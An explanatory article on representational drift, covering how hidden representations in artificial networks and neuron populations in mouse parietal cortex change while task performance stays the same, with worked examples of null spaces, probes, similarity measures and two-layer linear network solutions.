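# When a neural network's internal representations move and its task performance does not

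## What it means for an internal code to move while the task survives

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made up of units. Each unit has a number called its activity. The activities in one layer determine those in the next through connection weights, which training adjusts. The representation of an input is the pattern of activity it produces in a chosen layer. Neuroscientists use the same word for brains, where the pattern is the firing of a population of neurons. For a fixed set of inputs, the representation is a table of numbers with one row per input and one column per unit, as in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

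A network's internal representations can change while its answers stay the same. *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) reviews this problem in neuroscience, where recordings showed that mice kept navigating a familiar virtual maze while the neurons active during the task changed over weeks. The same problem arises in artificial networks when they undergo further training, when noise or context alters their activity, and when a researcher overwrites that activity mid-run. A tool fitted to the old activity may then give wrong readings even though the network performs as well as before.

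The task function is the mapping from inputs to outputs on which performance is scored. The readout is the network's own set of downstream weights that turns a representation into an output. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits to a representation to read some property from it, such as whether a sentence is true or where an animal is in a maze. Researchers tend to keep probes simple so that, as *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) explains, the accuracy reflects the representation and depends little on the probe's own learning.

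The network itself does not use the probe, so a good probe shows that a property can be recovered from the activity, but not whether the readout uses it. A network's use of a representation can also change while the representation stays largely intact. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes this in language models, where further training changed how the model used its representation of a text when answering.

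### Two units and a sum

For example, a layer might have two hidden units (units between input and output) with activities h₁ and h₂, and a readout that outputs h₁ + h₂. A researcher has fitted a probe that computes h₁ − h₂.

| Activity (h₁, h₂) | Output, h₁ + h₂ | Probe, h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the starting point | 4 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | −2 |
| (4, 2) | 6 | 2 |

When the activity moves from (3, 1) to (1, 3), unit 2 gains what unit 1 loses, so the output stays at 4. The probe changes from 2 to −2, which reverses the answer if the researcher reads its sign as a yes or no. When the activity moves to (4, 2) instead, the output rises to 6 and the probe stays at 2. Someone who watched only the probe would notice the change that left the output the same and miss the one that altered it.

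We call any such change in the representation of the same input a displacement. The displacement from (3, 1) to (1, 3) is (−2, 2), whose entries add up to zero, as do those of every displacement of the form (a, −a). These displacements make up the null space of the readout, the directions in which activity can change without changing the readout's output. For a linear readout with weight matrix B, the null space contains every displacement d for which Bd = 0, so B(h + d) = Bh for any starting activity h.

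Most displacements combine a part that changes the output with a part that does not. Moving from (3, 1) to (5, 0) is a displacement of (2, −1), which splits into 1.5 × (1, −1) and 0.5 × (1, 1). The first part lies in the null space, and the second raises the output from 4 to 5. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, call these components output-null and output-potent. They worked with a brain-computer interface, a device that moves a cursor according to recorded neural activity, because the experimenter chooses its readout matrix and can calculate the null space exactly. Nobody has the corresponding matrix for an arm or a leg. In their set-up, two of the ten dimensions of activity drove the cursor and eight did not.

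A population of n units with k independent linear outputs has n − k null dimensions. Rule and colleagues infer that if a population has many more dimensions than its task, even random displacements will lie mostly in the null space. A displacement with no preferred direction has, on average, k/n of its squared length in the readout directions, or 0.2 percent for 1,000 units and two outputs. Small changes in the readout directions still add up over time, and they conclude that some continual correction has to hold the code in place over long periods.

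The null space depends on the readout. A second downstream unit that computed h₁ − h₂ would respond strongly to the move that left the sum unchanged, so a displacement that is harmless for one task can ruin performance on another. The null directions in the example are straight because the readout is linear. With further nonlinear layers downstream, the activity patterns that produce the same output usually form a curved set. *Stability through plasticity* allows for this by writing behaviour as a general function Z(Y) of neural activity Y, which can be a simple linear readout.

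### What becomes of a displacement

When a displacement lies in the readout's null space, the rest of the network does not need to change, because the readout computes the same output from the new activity, as it did at (1, 3).

The readout may also change to compensate. Suppose that further training adds (1, 1) to the hidden activity for every input. With the old readout, every output is 2 too high. If training also reduces the readout's added constant by 2, the outputs are correct again, even though both the hidden activity and the readout have changed. Rule and colleagues suggest that brain areas downstream of a rotated code would similarly adjust how they interpret it.

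Such an adjustment needs a signal to drive it, which could be reward after a correct choice. Rule and colleagues propose another, an error signal that arises when the activity a brain region receives differs from its prediction. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* makes the corresponding point for artificial networks, where the readout stays aligned with wandering hidden weights only as long as a learning signal continues. Micou and O’Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, consider a readout with no such signal, where changes in the tuning of its input neurons must be inferred from the correlations among them. This inference is ambiguous because the same change in activity could come from a change in the code or in the outside world.

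In a recurrent network, where units feed back on one another over time, the dynamics may undo the displacement. If the feedback halves the distance to (3, 1) at every step, a push to (4, 2) decays through (3.5, 1.5) and (3.25, 1.25), and the output falls from 6 to 5 to 4.5 on its way back to 4. An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which activity returns after a small push. If the task scores the output only after a delay, the push may not affect the score.

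If none of these happens, the displacement reaches the output, as it did when 4 became 6. Even then, performance may not fall if the scoring is coarse enough. If the task is to report the sum, 6 is an error, but if it is only to decide whether the sum exceeds 3, both values give the right answer. One displacement can also have several of these outcomes at once, with one part in the null space, another part decaying and the rest reaching the output.

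The possible outcomes depend on whether the weights have changed. After training, or synaptic plasticity in a brain, changes the weights, the same input produces the same changed activity each time until the weights change again. Activity can also move while the weights stay fixed, because of noise, a different context before the input, or a causal intervention, in which a researcher replaces the activity during a run. The readout weights then cannot compensate. Unless activity elsewhere in the network offsets the displacement, it must lie in the readout's null space, decay, or reach the output. A probe can fail whether or not the weights have changed, so its failure alone does not identify the cause.

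### Drift, learning and forgetting

van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, define representational drift as a change in the neural representation of a task without a change in performance on that task. By a task they mean a group of inputs over which the system has to make decisions, such as a collection of images to classify. If performance improves or deteriorates along with the representation, they speak of learning or forgetting. They also require that the changes accumulate and do not eventually revert to the original state, which excludes passing fluctuations from attention or from the random release of transmitter at synapses.

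Their formal version writes the activity of layer l as h_l = h_{l−1} · w_l + ε, where w_l is the incoming weights and ε is noise that reverts to its mean. Drift occurs when changed weights produce a different h_l while the network's input x and output y stay the same. In the two-unit network, a weight change that permanently turned (3, 1) into (1, 3) and left the sums for all other inputs unchanged would be drift, but a momentary swap would not. A permanent move to (4, 2) would be learning if 6 is the better answer and forgetting if it is the worse one.

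Whether a change counts as drift depends on the task, which matters for networks that learn several tasks in turn. When training on a new task ruins performance on an old one, the representations of the old task usually change a great deal, but none of that change is drift by this definition. If performance on the old task holds, changes in its representations may be drift with respect to that task, even though the network is learning the new one. This is possible because many weight settings can solve a task equally well. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) calls the set of these settings a solution manifold, along which hidden activity can vary while the function stays the same.

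van der Veldt and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty in applying their definition. It assumes identical inputs and identical behaviour at the two times of measurement, which animals rarely provide, so they recommend long periods and as many sampling sessions as possible. An artificial network can receive exactly the same inputs twice. For such a network the harder part is deciding how finely to score performance before calling it unchanged.

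Lasting changes in excitability, a neuron's readiness to fire, can produce drift even when the synapses don't change. Van der Veldt and colleagues accept this, and *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism for it. The nearest equivalent in an artificial network is a change in a unit's bias or gain. Training sets both along with the weights, so it makes sense to group them with the weights.

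Micou and O'Leary define drift somewhat differently, as cumulative changes in a population's tuning that learning or behavioural observations cannot entirely explain. They exclude representations that become more precise or more efficient over time, for instance by using fewer neurons. A network whose code slowly became sparser at constant performance would therefore be drifting under the 2025 definition but not under theirs. They add that drift in their sense degrades the performance of a fixed decoder. Drift under the 2025 definition need not do so, because activity can change in directions that have no weight in a particular decoder.

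### Frozen and refitted probes

After a representation moves, a researcher can keep the probe as first fitted (a frozen probe) or fit it again with new labelled examples (a refitted probe). Suppose input A produces (3, 1) and input B produces (0, 2), so that the outputs, h₁ + h₂, are 4 and 2. The probe h₁ − h₂ gives 2 for A and −2 for B, and its sign tells them apart. A change in the weights then swaps the roles of the two units, so that A produces (1, 3) and B produces (2, 0). The outputs are still 4 and 2, but the frozen probe now labels both inputs wrongly, while a refitted probe, h₂ − h₁, labels both correctly.

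The AUROC is a common measure of how well a probe separates two classes. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With A as the positive class, the frozen probe has an AUROC of 1 before the swap and 0 after it. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe still separates the classes but ranks them in reverse order. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on a threshold. If every representation instead moves from its original place by (2, −2), again without changing the outputs, the probe gives 6 for A and 2 for B. Both scores are positive, so classifying by sign gets half the labels wrong, but the AUROC is still 1.

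When a frozen probe fails but a refitted one succeeds, the property is still linearly readable but has moved relative to the old probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) calls such a frozen probe stale. When both probes fail, the network may have lost the information or may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Partial losses are harder to interpret. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that the gap between the two probes shows only that a fixed probe has become less compatible with the later network, not how much of the change is rotation and how much is lost information. The refitted probe's own loss does not measure how much information is gone either, because the probe can do worse for other reasons, such as too few new examples.

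Neuroscientists usually call a frozen probe a "fixed decoder". In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), the heading "Frozen linear probes" refers instead to new probes trained on a network whose weights no longer change.

### Similarity scores

Some measures compare representations without reference to any particular property. Cosine similarity, for example, is the cosine of the angle between two activity patterns. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between (3, 1) and (1, 3) it is 0.6, and between (3, 1) and (4, 2) it is about 0.99. By this measure, the move from (3, 1) to (1, 3), which did not change the output, is much larger than the move to (4, 2).

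A representational similarity matrix records how similar the representations of each pair of inputs are. In *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) compute each entry by multiplying each unit's activities for the two inputs and averaging over units. For A and B in the example, the entry is (3 × 0 + 1 × 2)/2 = 1, and it is still 1 after the swap. They point out that rotating the whole code leaves the matrix unchanged, so single neurons can reorganise completely without affecting behaviour.

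That conclusion holds only if the readout changes to match the rotation. If both patterns rotate by 90 degrees, A becomes (−1, 3) and B becomes (−2, 0). The matrix stays the same, but the old readout now gives 2 and −2 instead of 4 and 2. A readout that computes h₂ − h₁ would restore the original values. The matrix can also change while the outputs stay the same. If A moves from (3, 1) to (1, 3) and B stays at (0, 2), the entry for the pair rises from 1 to 3, but both outputs are unchanged.

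Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, condenses the comparison of two such matrices into one number between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. They argued that an index which every invertible linear transformation leaves unchanged cannot measure similarity meaningfully when a representation has more dimensions than there are data points. The calculation, as *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) lays it out, builds a similarity matrix for each representation, centres both matrices and takes their normalised overlap. If X and Y are the two tables of activity with the mean of each column removed, linear CKA equals

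‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (2023) notes that rotations and uniform rescaling leave the value unchanged. Doubling all activity in the two-unit layer therefore gives a CKA of exactly 1 and turns an output of 4 into 8. As *Similarity of Neural Network Models* puts the general rule, a measure can distinguish two representations only if they differ by more than the transformations it disregards. A readout with fixed weights disregards a different set, its own null space, so a CKA of 1 is compatible with wrong answers and a lower value with correct ones.

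## Mouse parietal cortex: changing neurons, unchanged navigation

The posterior parietal cortex lies between the parts of the brain that process the senses and those that control movement. In rodents, it helps turn what the animal sees into a choice of where to go. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues followed neurons in this area for weeks while mice performed a task they had already learned (*Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, 2017). Earlier studies had typically recorded different neurons each day, so it was unclear whether a neuron kept the same role after learning.

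### The maze and the recordings

Each mouse ran on a ball to move through a virtual T-shaped maze, 4.5 metres long, shown on a curved screen. The walls at the start were either white or black. Over the next 2.25 metres they had the same grey stripes on every trial, so the mouse approached the junction with the cue out of sight. The mouse earned a reward by turning left after white walls or right after black ones. After four to eight weeks of training, the mice performed almost perfectly, even on the first few trials of each day, which suggests that they were not relearning the task daily.

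Driscoll and colleagues gave the neurons a protein that glows when calcium rises inside an active cell, and watched them through a small window in the skull. They recorded 100 to 300 neurons at a time in each of five mice, over three to eight weeks. Mistaking one cell for its neighbour would look like drift, so they located the cells again each day, matched them by position and surroundings, checked each match by eye and left out any day when they could not confidently identify a cell.

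The task depends on activity in or near this area. In separate mice, Driscoll and colleagues silenced the area during some trials by using light to switch on its inhibitory neurons, and correct choices fell from about 85 percent to just above chance. The effect was much the same weeks after the mice had mastered the task. They acknowledge that the silencing may have spread beyond the parietal cortex, but the result makes it unlikely that the task had become a habit for which the mice no longer needed the changing neurons.

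### How the neurons changed

On any one day, a typical active neuron fired at a particular place in the maze, and together the neurons covered its whole length. Sorted by their preferred places, they fired in an orderly sequence. When Driscoll and colleagues applied the same order to recordings made weeks later, the sequence was mostly gone, but sorting the neurons again revealed a new one. Some neurons had lost their preferred place or moved it. Others gained one at a steady rate, so the proportion of neurons with a preferred place hardly changed. Measurement noise explains part of the apparent change, since only 83 percent of preferred places counted as consistent even between the odd and even trials of a single session. But the chance that a neuron kept its place continued to fall with time, until it approached the level expected from randomly shuffling the neurons.

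The set of neurons that distinguished the two kinds of trial also changed. On a given day, about 29 percent of active neurons distinguished the trials better than chance, but only about 2 percent of these did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Neurons mostly gained or lost a preference. Only 4.7 percent of cells switched from clearly preferring one kind of trial to clearly preferring the other.

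A mouse that gradually changed how it ran could produce the same changes in activity even if each neuron's relationship to behaviour stayed the same. To check this, Driscoll and colleagues fitted a model to each neuron that predicted its activity from the animal's position and running, the cues and the rewards. A model fitted on one day predicted the neuron's activity well on neighbouring days, but after several weeks it did no better than assuming a constant firing rate. Only about 7 percent of neurons kept a consistent relationship to behaviour over gaps of 10 to 20 days. Differences in behaviour from trial to trial had a small effect on the population's activity compared with the changes over time.

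Two of the mice then learned two more wall patterns, each with its own correct turn, while still performing well on the original pair. Neurons' responses changed somewhat faster within a session when a new pattern was present, but their rate of change across days stayed about the same. Neurons that had recently responded to the old patterns were more likely than others to respond to the new ones.

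### Decoders fitted on one day

A decoder, or probe, that predicts the kind of trial from the activity of many neurons degraded less over time than the models of single neurons. Driscoll and colleagues fitted linear decoders on one day and tested them up to 20 days later. Accuracy fell as the interval grew but stayed above chance, and decoders with more neurons did better.

They explain this by noting that neurons rarely switched from signaling one turn to signaling the other. Suppose ten neurons each signal a left turn. If five fall silent, the other five still signal left, but if five switch to signaling right, the two groups cancel out. Most of the changes in the parietal cortex were of the first kind, so they lay largely in the null space of a decoder that distinguishes left from right. Random changes in a large population would also lie largely in that null space, so the neurons don't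 need to coordinate. Still, a decoder that was updated as the neurons changed would extract more information.

In their 2019 review, Rule and colleagues consider two ways the brain might keep a memory through such changes. A subset of stable neurons might hold it, or the code might be so redundant that a readout stays steady while single cells change. The stable neurons in these recordings seem unlikely to hold the memory. Along most of the maze, the type of trial could be decoded better from the 20 least consistent neurons than from the 20 most consistent, which did well only near the end, around the turn. Silencing the area during the first half of the maze's stem greatly impaired the mice, but doing so during the second half had no significant effect. The mice thus seem to need the area most where its changeable neurons carry more of the information. Stable neurons could still exist among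 the many cells outside the microscope's view.

### One decoder for many days

Of the neurons with strong preferences for a place, 60 percent had changed them within two weeks and 80 percent within 30 days. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, returned to the same recordings to find out how much of this change a redundant code could absorb. They set the decoders a harder test than left against right, which a badly degraded code can still pass. Their decoders had to recover the animal's position, speed and view angle from moment to moment, using

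x̂(t) = Mᵀz(t),

where z(t) is the activity of the recorded neurons at time t, M is a list of weights, one per neuron, and x̂(t) is the estimate. Such a decoder resembles a single downstream neuron that adds up its inputs.

A decoder fitted and tested on the same day missed the mouse's position by 47 centimetres on average, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. Its average error for speed was 9.6 centimetres per second, against roughly 20 to 25 for guessing. It did least well on view angle, with an error of 13.8 degrees against 20 to 30. About ten well-chosen neurons were enough for good decoding on a given day, but the best ten soon changed. At most 1 percent of cells consistently ranked among the most informative 10 percent.

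A decoder fitted on one day again did worse on other days, and the error grew with the interval. A single fixed decoder might still work on every day. Suppose three neurons each signal the animal's position, and only the first changes its behaviour during the week. A decoder fitted on Monday will probably use all three and be inaccurate by Friday. One fitted to the whole week will ignore the first neuron. It will do slightly worse than Monday's decoder on Monday, because it uses less information, but it will keep working all week.

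Rule and colleagues looked for a decoder of this kind by pooling the sessions and choosing the single M that minimised the total squared error,

Σ_d ‖x_d − Mᵀz_d‖²,

where d runs over the days. They used four mice, with 101 to 146 neurons that they could follow through 7 to 10 sessions, over spans of 7 to 15 days. In all four, the many-day decoder recovered the task variables with errors only slightly larger than those of decoders fitted to each day separately, though the difference was statistically significant. It did much better than a decoder fitted after they had shuffled the identities of the neurons on each day, which shows that the days shared a good deal of their code.

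Redundancy alone might have produced that result. To test this, Rule and colleagues built synthetic data in which an invented quantity depended on real neural activity through a set of weights that changed at random from day to day. They matched the noise and the rate of change so that one-day decoders lost accuracy as fast as they did on the real recordings. A many-day decoder lost accuracy faster on the synthetic data than on the real data. When the researchers confined the random changes to between 14 and 26 directions, about a fifth of the total, the synthetic data matched the real results in three of the four mice. A fixed decoder can stay more accurate under such confined drift because it can give little weight to the directions that change. The researchers do not claim that drift in the brain must take this form.

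### How much of the drift reaches the coding directions

Nobody knows the weights with which the rest of the brain reads the parietal cortex, so the recordings can't show what percentage of the drift lies inside the null space. Rule and colleagues instead compared the drift with two sets of directions that they could measure. Activity changes along the first set, which they call behaviour-coding, as the mouse moves through the maze. Activity varies along the second set, the noise directions, from trial to trial at the same place.

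They took the change in average activity at one place between two sessions, Δμ, and calculated

φ² = ΔμᵀΣΔμ / (|Δμ|² λ_max).

For the noise directions, Σ is the covariance matrix of the trial-to-trial variation and λ_max is the variance along its most variable direction. A φ of 1 means the drift points exactly along that direction. A random change would also partly align with it, so they rescaled the result as ρ = (φ − φ₀)/(1 − φ₀), where φ₀ is the value expected by chance. ρ is 0 for chance alignment and 1 for perfect alignment. They used a similar score for the coding directions.

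The drift scored 0.36 on average for the noise directions and 0.15 for the coding directions. Random drift would score above about 0.07 for the coding directions only one time in twenty. So the drift aligned more with directions in which the population already varied harmlessly from trial to trial, but part of it affected the code for position. The score depends on how activity varies along each direction as well as on where the drift points, so 0.15 does not mean 15 percent of the drift.

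Rule and colleagues conclude that drift will eventually destroy any readout with fixed weights, extrapolating from at most 15 days of data. Over those days, keeping one decoder made decoding only slightly worse.

### How far the readout would have to change

Rule and colleagues estimated how much the weights would have to change to follow the drift that escapes the null space, without assuming any particular way of learning. They fitted a separate decoder M_d for each day but penalised differences between consecutive ones, minimising

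(1 − λ) Σ_d ‖x_d − M_dᵀz_d‖² + λ Σ_d ‖M_{d+1} − M_d‖².

At λ = 0 each day has its own best decoder, and as λ approaches 1 the solution approaches a single decoder for all days. Intermediate values show how accurate the decoders can be if they change by a given amount between days.

They then tried the least mean squares rule, which a real synapse might follow. After each prediction, it changes every weight according to the latest error and the activity of that weight's input neuron. They also ran the rule on the synthetic data with unconfined random drift.

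| Readout | Change in weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One decoder for all days | None | Slightly below a new decoder each day |
| Daily decoders with a penalty on change | About 12–25 percent per session | Close to a new decoder each day |
| Least mean squares rule | About 10 percent per day | Close to one decoder for all days |
| Same rule on randomly drifting data | 93 percent per day | Average accuracy achieved on the real data |

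The contrast between 10 and 93 percent is further evidence that the real drift is far from random. The required change would probably be smaller in a brain, where a neuron receives at least ten times as many inputs as these decoders had. When Rule and colleagues combined cells from several mice into an artificial population of 1,238, a change of less than 4 percent per day was enough.

The researchers gave the learning rule the mouse's true position at every step, information that a brain may not have. The recordings do not test whether brain circuits receive the error signals that Rule and colleagues propose. The calculation therefore suggests that the amount of compensation required of the readout is plausible, but leaves open whether this compensation happens.

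### Drift in other brain areas

Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025), in *Statistical learning and representational drift*, list reports of drift in the motor, olfactory, visual and auditory cortices, the area of mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers, and the hippocampus. The amount varies. Driscoll and colleagues found their results closer to those from the hippocampus than to those from sensory and motor areas, where many studies had seen little or no change, and they suggest that areas which form new associations can be less stable. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, found drift in humans too, using brain scans of eight people who looked at photographs in repeated sessions over a year. They fitted a model of how the first visual area of the cortex responds to images to one session, and it predicted the responses in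 another session less well the more sessions lay between the two. Most of the change was a shift in the average response of each small block of tissue. The shift may reflect changes in arousal as people grew used to the scanner, so its cause may differ from that of the changes in mouse neurons.

### Changes in excitability

The decoders show what changes a readout would have to handle, but not why the neurons change. Many accounts attribute the drift to ongoing changes in synapses, much as noise in continued training can make an artificial network's representations drift. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, Haimerl and Machens instead simulate a network whose synaptic weights stay fixed while the neurons' firing thresholds drift.

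The network's output y has to track its input x. Each neuron n has a coding direction D_n, set by the weights, and fires when the error in that direction, D_nᵀ(x − y), reaches its threshold. Each spike moves y back towards x and inhibits neurons with similar coding directions. If one neuron's threshold rises, it fires less and so inhibits its neighbours less. They take over part of its range, and their preferred inputs shift towards that neuron's. A recording would show one neuron becoming less active and others changing their tuning. The output would still track the input, but the network would tolerate slightly larger errors in the less active neuron's coding direction.

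In a simulation with 2,592 neurons, small changes in threshold made neurons start or stop coding for a place in the same proportion as in real recordings, while the network's own readout stayed accurate. But a decoder fitted to 5 percent of the active neurons on one day got worse on later days, and one fitted across many days recovered much of the lost accuracy. Rule and colleagues found a similar pattern in the parietal cortex, so the simulation makes a failing decoder weaker evidence that the brain's own readout is failing. A fitted decoder follows the neurons' preferred inputs, which depend on their neighbours' thresholds, whereas the network's readout uses the fixed coding directions. A researcher with only 100 to 150 neurons could easily miss a readout that works every day.

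Changes in excitability and changes in synaptic weights affect the tuning of single neurons differently. If the weights are fixed, changes in excitability can shift a neuron's preferred input only so far, so the distribution of shifts should stop widening. In a version of the model with noisy synaptic learning, the shifts had no such limit and eventually spread evenly over all angles. Long recordings of the same neurons could therefore distinguish the two causes. Haimerl and Machens point to the motor cortex, where shifts in preferred direction stayed within 90 degrees.

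The parietal recordings give mixed evidence for a limit on how far neurons' preferences shift. Few neurons reversed their preference between the two kinds of trial, which is consistent with a limit. But the chance that a neuron kept its preferred place fell almost to the level expected from random reshuffling, which should not happen if neurons are anchored. Neither result is a clean test, because parietal neurons respond to mixtures of position, cue and movement, and a limit on the shift is harder to define for such mixtures.

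### Changes in what the animal samples

Drift could also begin outside the recorded area if an animal looks at the same scene differently from one week to the next. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the gaze of 14 adults who freely viewed photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. They mapped where each person looked during each viewing and measured the distance between maps from different sessions. Gaze became more concentrated with repetition, and maps differed more when more sessions separated them.

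To test how this could affect a neural code, they dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had looked at less and fed the result to CORnet-S. This is an artificial network whose four stages model successive areas of the primate visual system. Its weights were fixed, but at all four stages its activity differed more between viewings that were more sessions apart. Shuffling the fixations across sessions removed the trend.

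The experiment shows that changes in gaze can cause drift-like changes, but it provides little evidence about how much of the drift in real brains they cause. Yuan and colleagues recorded no neurons, and the number of sessions between two viewings explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in the distance between gaze maps. Haimerl and Machens cite stronger evidence from hippocampal recordings in freely flying bats, where changes in the flight path accounted for all of the apparent drift. The definition of drift used by van der Veldt and colleagues requires the same input at both times, so it would exclude apparent drift of this kind.

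If sampling is the cause, drift should shrink once an analysis accounts for where the animal looks and how it moves, and it should be larger for rich natural scenes than for simple patterns. Some recordings from the visual cortex show drift for films but stable responses to striped gratings. In the parietal study, drift remained even though the models of single neurons accounted for position and running, but the models did not include eye movements. Driscoll and colleagues concede that an unmeasured behaviour could mislead the models if it was correlated with a measured one on some days and not on others. Recording neurons and gaze together would show how much drift remains unexplained, but this is difficult in mice, which have no central point of sharp vision and can move their eyes independently of each other.

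### Preserved similarities

In the view of Eppler and colleagues, a percept depends on how similar its activity pattern is to the patterns for other things, so the patterns can all change without altering the percept as long as their similarities persist. In recordings from the auditory cortex of 12 mice, the responses of single neurons to 15 pure tones changed over days, but the similarities between the population's responses to the tones remained largely stable. Roth and Merriam found the same stability in the human visual cortex over a year.

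The proposed cause is a balance between two kinds of synaptic change. Random changes would make the overlap between any two patterns wander, while continual learning of the regularities in the environment, even a familiar one, would keep restoring it. If so, the overlap should start to wander when an animal loses access to those regularities. Eppler and colleagues cite an experiment in the mouse visual cortex in which sensory deprivation altered the direction of drift but not its size, which fits a process that directs random change. The human data are weaker support for the mechanism, because if drift adds the same shift to the responses to every image, the differences between the responses survive without any learning.

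In the parietal cortex, Driscoll and colleagues found that the overall spread of correlations between neurons stayed similar from day to day, as did the amount of information about trial type. This doesn't show that the same pairs of maze positions kept the same similarity. Tracking those pairs over weeks, and testing a decoder fitted to many days on held-out sessions, would help distinguish the preserved-similarity account from the excitability account. The whole code can rotate while similarities are preserved, and if it does, the readout has to change with it. In the excitability model, one set of readout weights keeps working throughout, and a decoder fitted to enough neurons and days should come close to those weights.

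## Two-layer linear networks: every hidden code that gives the same answers

Researchers know every weight in an artificial network, unlike in a mouse's brain. For one simple kind of network, they can also write down every setting of the weights that solves a task. Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe do this in *Not all solutions are created equal*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

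Their network has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The input weights W₁ turn an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the readout W₂ turns the hidden activity into the output,

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

The single matrix W₂W₁ computes the same function as the two-layer network, but the two-layer network has a hidden representation that researchers can record, probe and compare. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output, every local minimum of the training error is also a global minimum. A solution is any pair of weight matrices that reaches the global minimum, and the analysis makes no assumption about how the network reached it.

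### One hidden unit

In the smallest case, the input is always 1 and the correct output is 2. The hidden activity then equals the input weight w₁, and every pair of w₁ and output weight w₂ with w₂·w₁ = 2 is a solution.

| Hidden activity w₁ | Readout w₂ | Network's output | w₁² + w₂² | Output of a readout frozen at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| √2 | √2 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 16.25 | 8 |

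The solution manifold of this task is the curve w₂ = 2/w₁. The hidden activity can take any value except zero. A probe fitted when the weights are (1, 2) multiplies the hidden activity by 2. After the weights move to (4, 0.5), the same probe outputs 8, while the network still outputs 2.

Task performance stays the same here because the readout shrinks by the same factor as the activity grows. The null space does not explain this, because one unit with one output has no null directions. Any change in the unit's activity would change the output if the readout stayed fixed.

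### Many hidden units

With more units, a matrix Q takes the place of the factor. Q can be any invertible matrix. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ gives

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂(Q⁻¹Q)W₁ = W₂W₁.

The hidden activity for every input changes from h to Qh, and the new readout cancels the change.

In the two-unit network from the introduction, input A produces (3, 1), input B produces (0, 2) and the readout adds the two units. If Q adds the activity of unit 2 to unit 1, A produces (4, 1) and B produces (2, 2). The matching readout, (1, 1)Q⁻¹, is (1, 0), so it uses only unit 1. The outputs are still 4 and 2, but the entry for A and B in the representational similarity matrix rises from 2 to 10. Braun and colleagues calculate this entry by adding the products over units without averaging them. If Q is a rotation or a reflection, QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so (Qh_A)ᵀ(Qh_B) = h_Aᵀh_B and the entry stays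 the same. Other choices of Q generally change it.

These replacements produce every solution only when the input and output have the same number of dimensions and the task uses all of them. Otherwise, there are other solutions too. Suppose a network receives readings from a thermometer, a humidity sensor and a pressure sensor, and has to report the temperature. The thermometer is relevant to the task and the humidity sensor is irrelevant. The pressure sensor read zero throughout training, so the training data contain no information about pressure.

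- The hidden layer may carry humidity as long as the readout cancels it. One unit could hold temperature plus humidity and another humidity alone, with a readout that subtracts the second from the first.
- The weights from the pressure sensor can have any value, since they always multiply zero.
- Readout weights can also have any value in hidden directions that no training input activates.

Braun and colleagues combine these freedoms in one formula. For the hidden activity H on the training inputs X, it reads

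H = Q√S VᵀX + Γ₁P_iX.

V and S contain the directions and strengths of the best linear map from inputs to targets, and P_i picks out the irrelevant part of the input. Q can now be any matrix that keeps the relevant directions distinct, and Γ₁ can be any matrix that lets the readout cancel the irrelevant part. The data determine V, S and P_i but leave Q and Γ₁ almost entirely free.

### Four kinds of solution

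Braun and colleagues then ask how much of this freedom remains when a solution must also keep a certain quantity small. In the table, ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Kind of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Do the data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the whole input–output map | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the hidden activity plus the readout | Yes |
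| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², all the weights | Yes |

Least-squares solutions leave the hidden code free because the extra requirement constrains only the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every Q. The only effect of this requirement is to make the network ignore the pressure sensor.

The two minimum-norm kinds penalise the layers separately, so stretching or shrinking the hidden activity changes the penalty. In the one-unit network, (w₁ − w₂)² cannot be negative, so w₁² + w₂² is at least 2w₁w₂ = 4. It equals 4 only when the two weights are equal, which leaves (√2, √2) and its mirror image (−√2, −√2). With an input of 1, the hidden activity equals the input weight, so both kinds have these two solutions. If the input were 3 and the correct output 6, the weights would still have to multiply to 2. The minimum weight-norm solution would stay at (√2, √2), with a hidden activity of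 4.24. The minimum representation-norm solution would make the readout weight equal to the hidden activity, and both would be √6, or about 2.45.

With many units, what remains free is a rotation or reflection R. The hidden activity of a minimum representation-norm solution is H = R√N Oᵀ, where the training data determine N and O. The similarity matrix is therefore

HᵀH = O√N RᵀR√N Oᵀ = ONOᵀ,

and R drops out. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the data fix its similarity matrix in this way, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on which solution the network happens to have.

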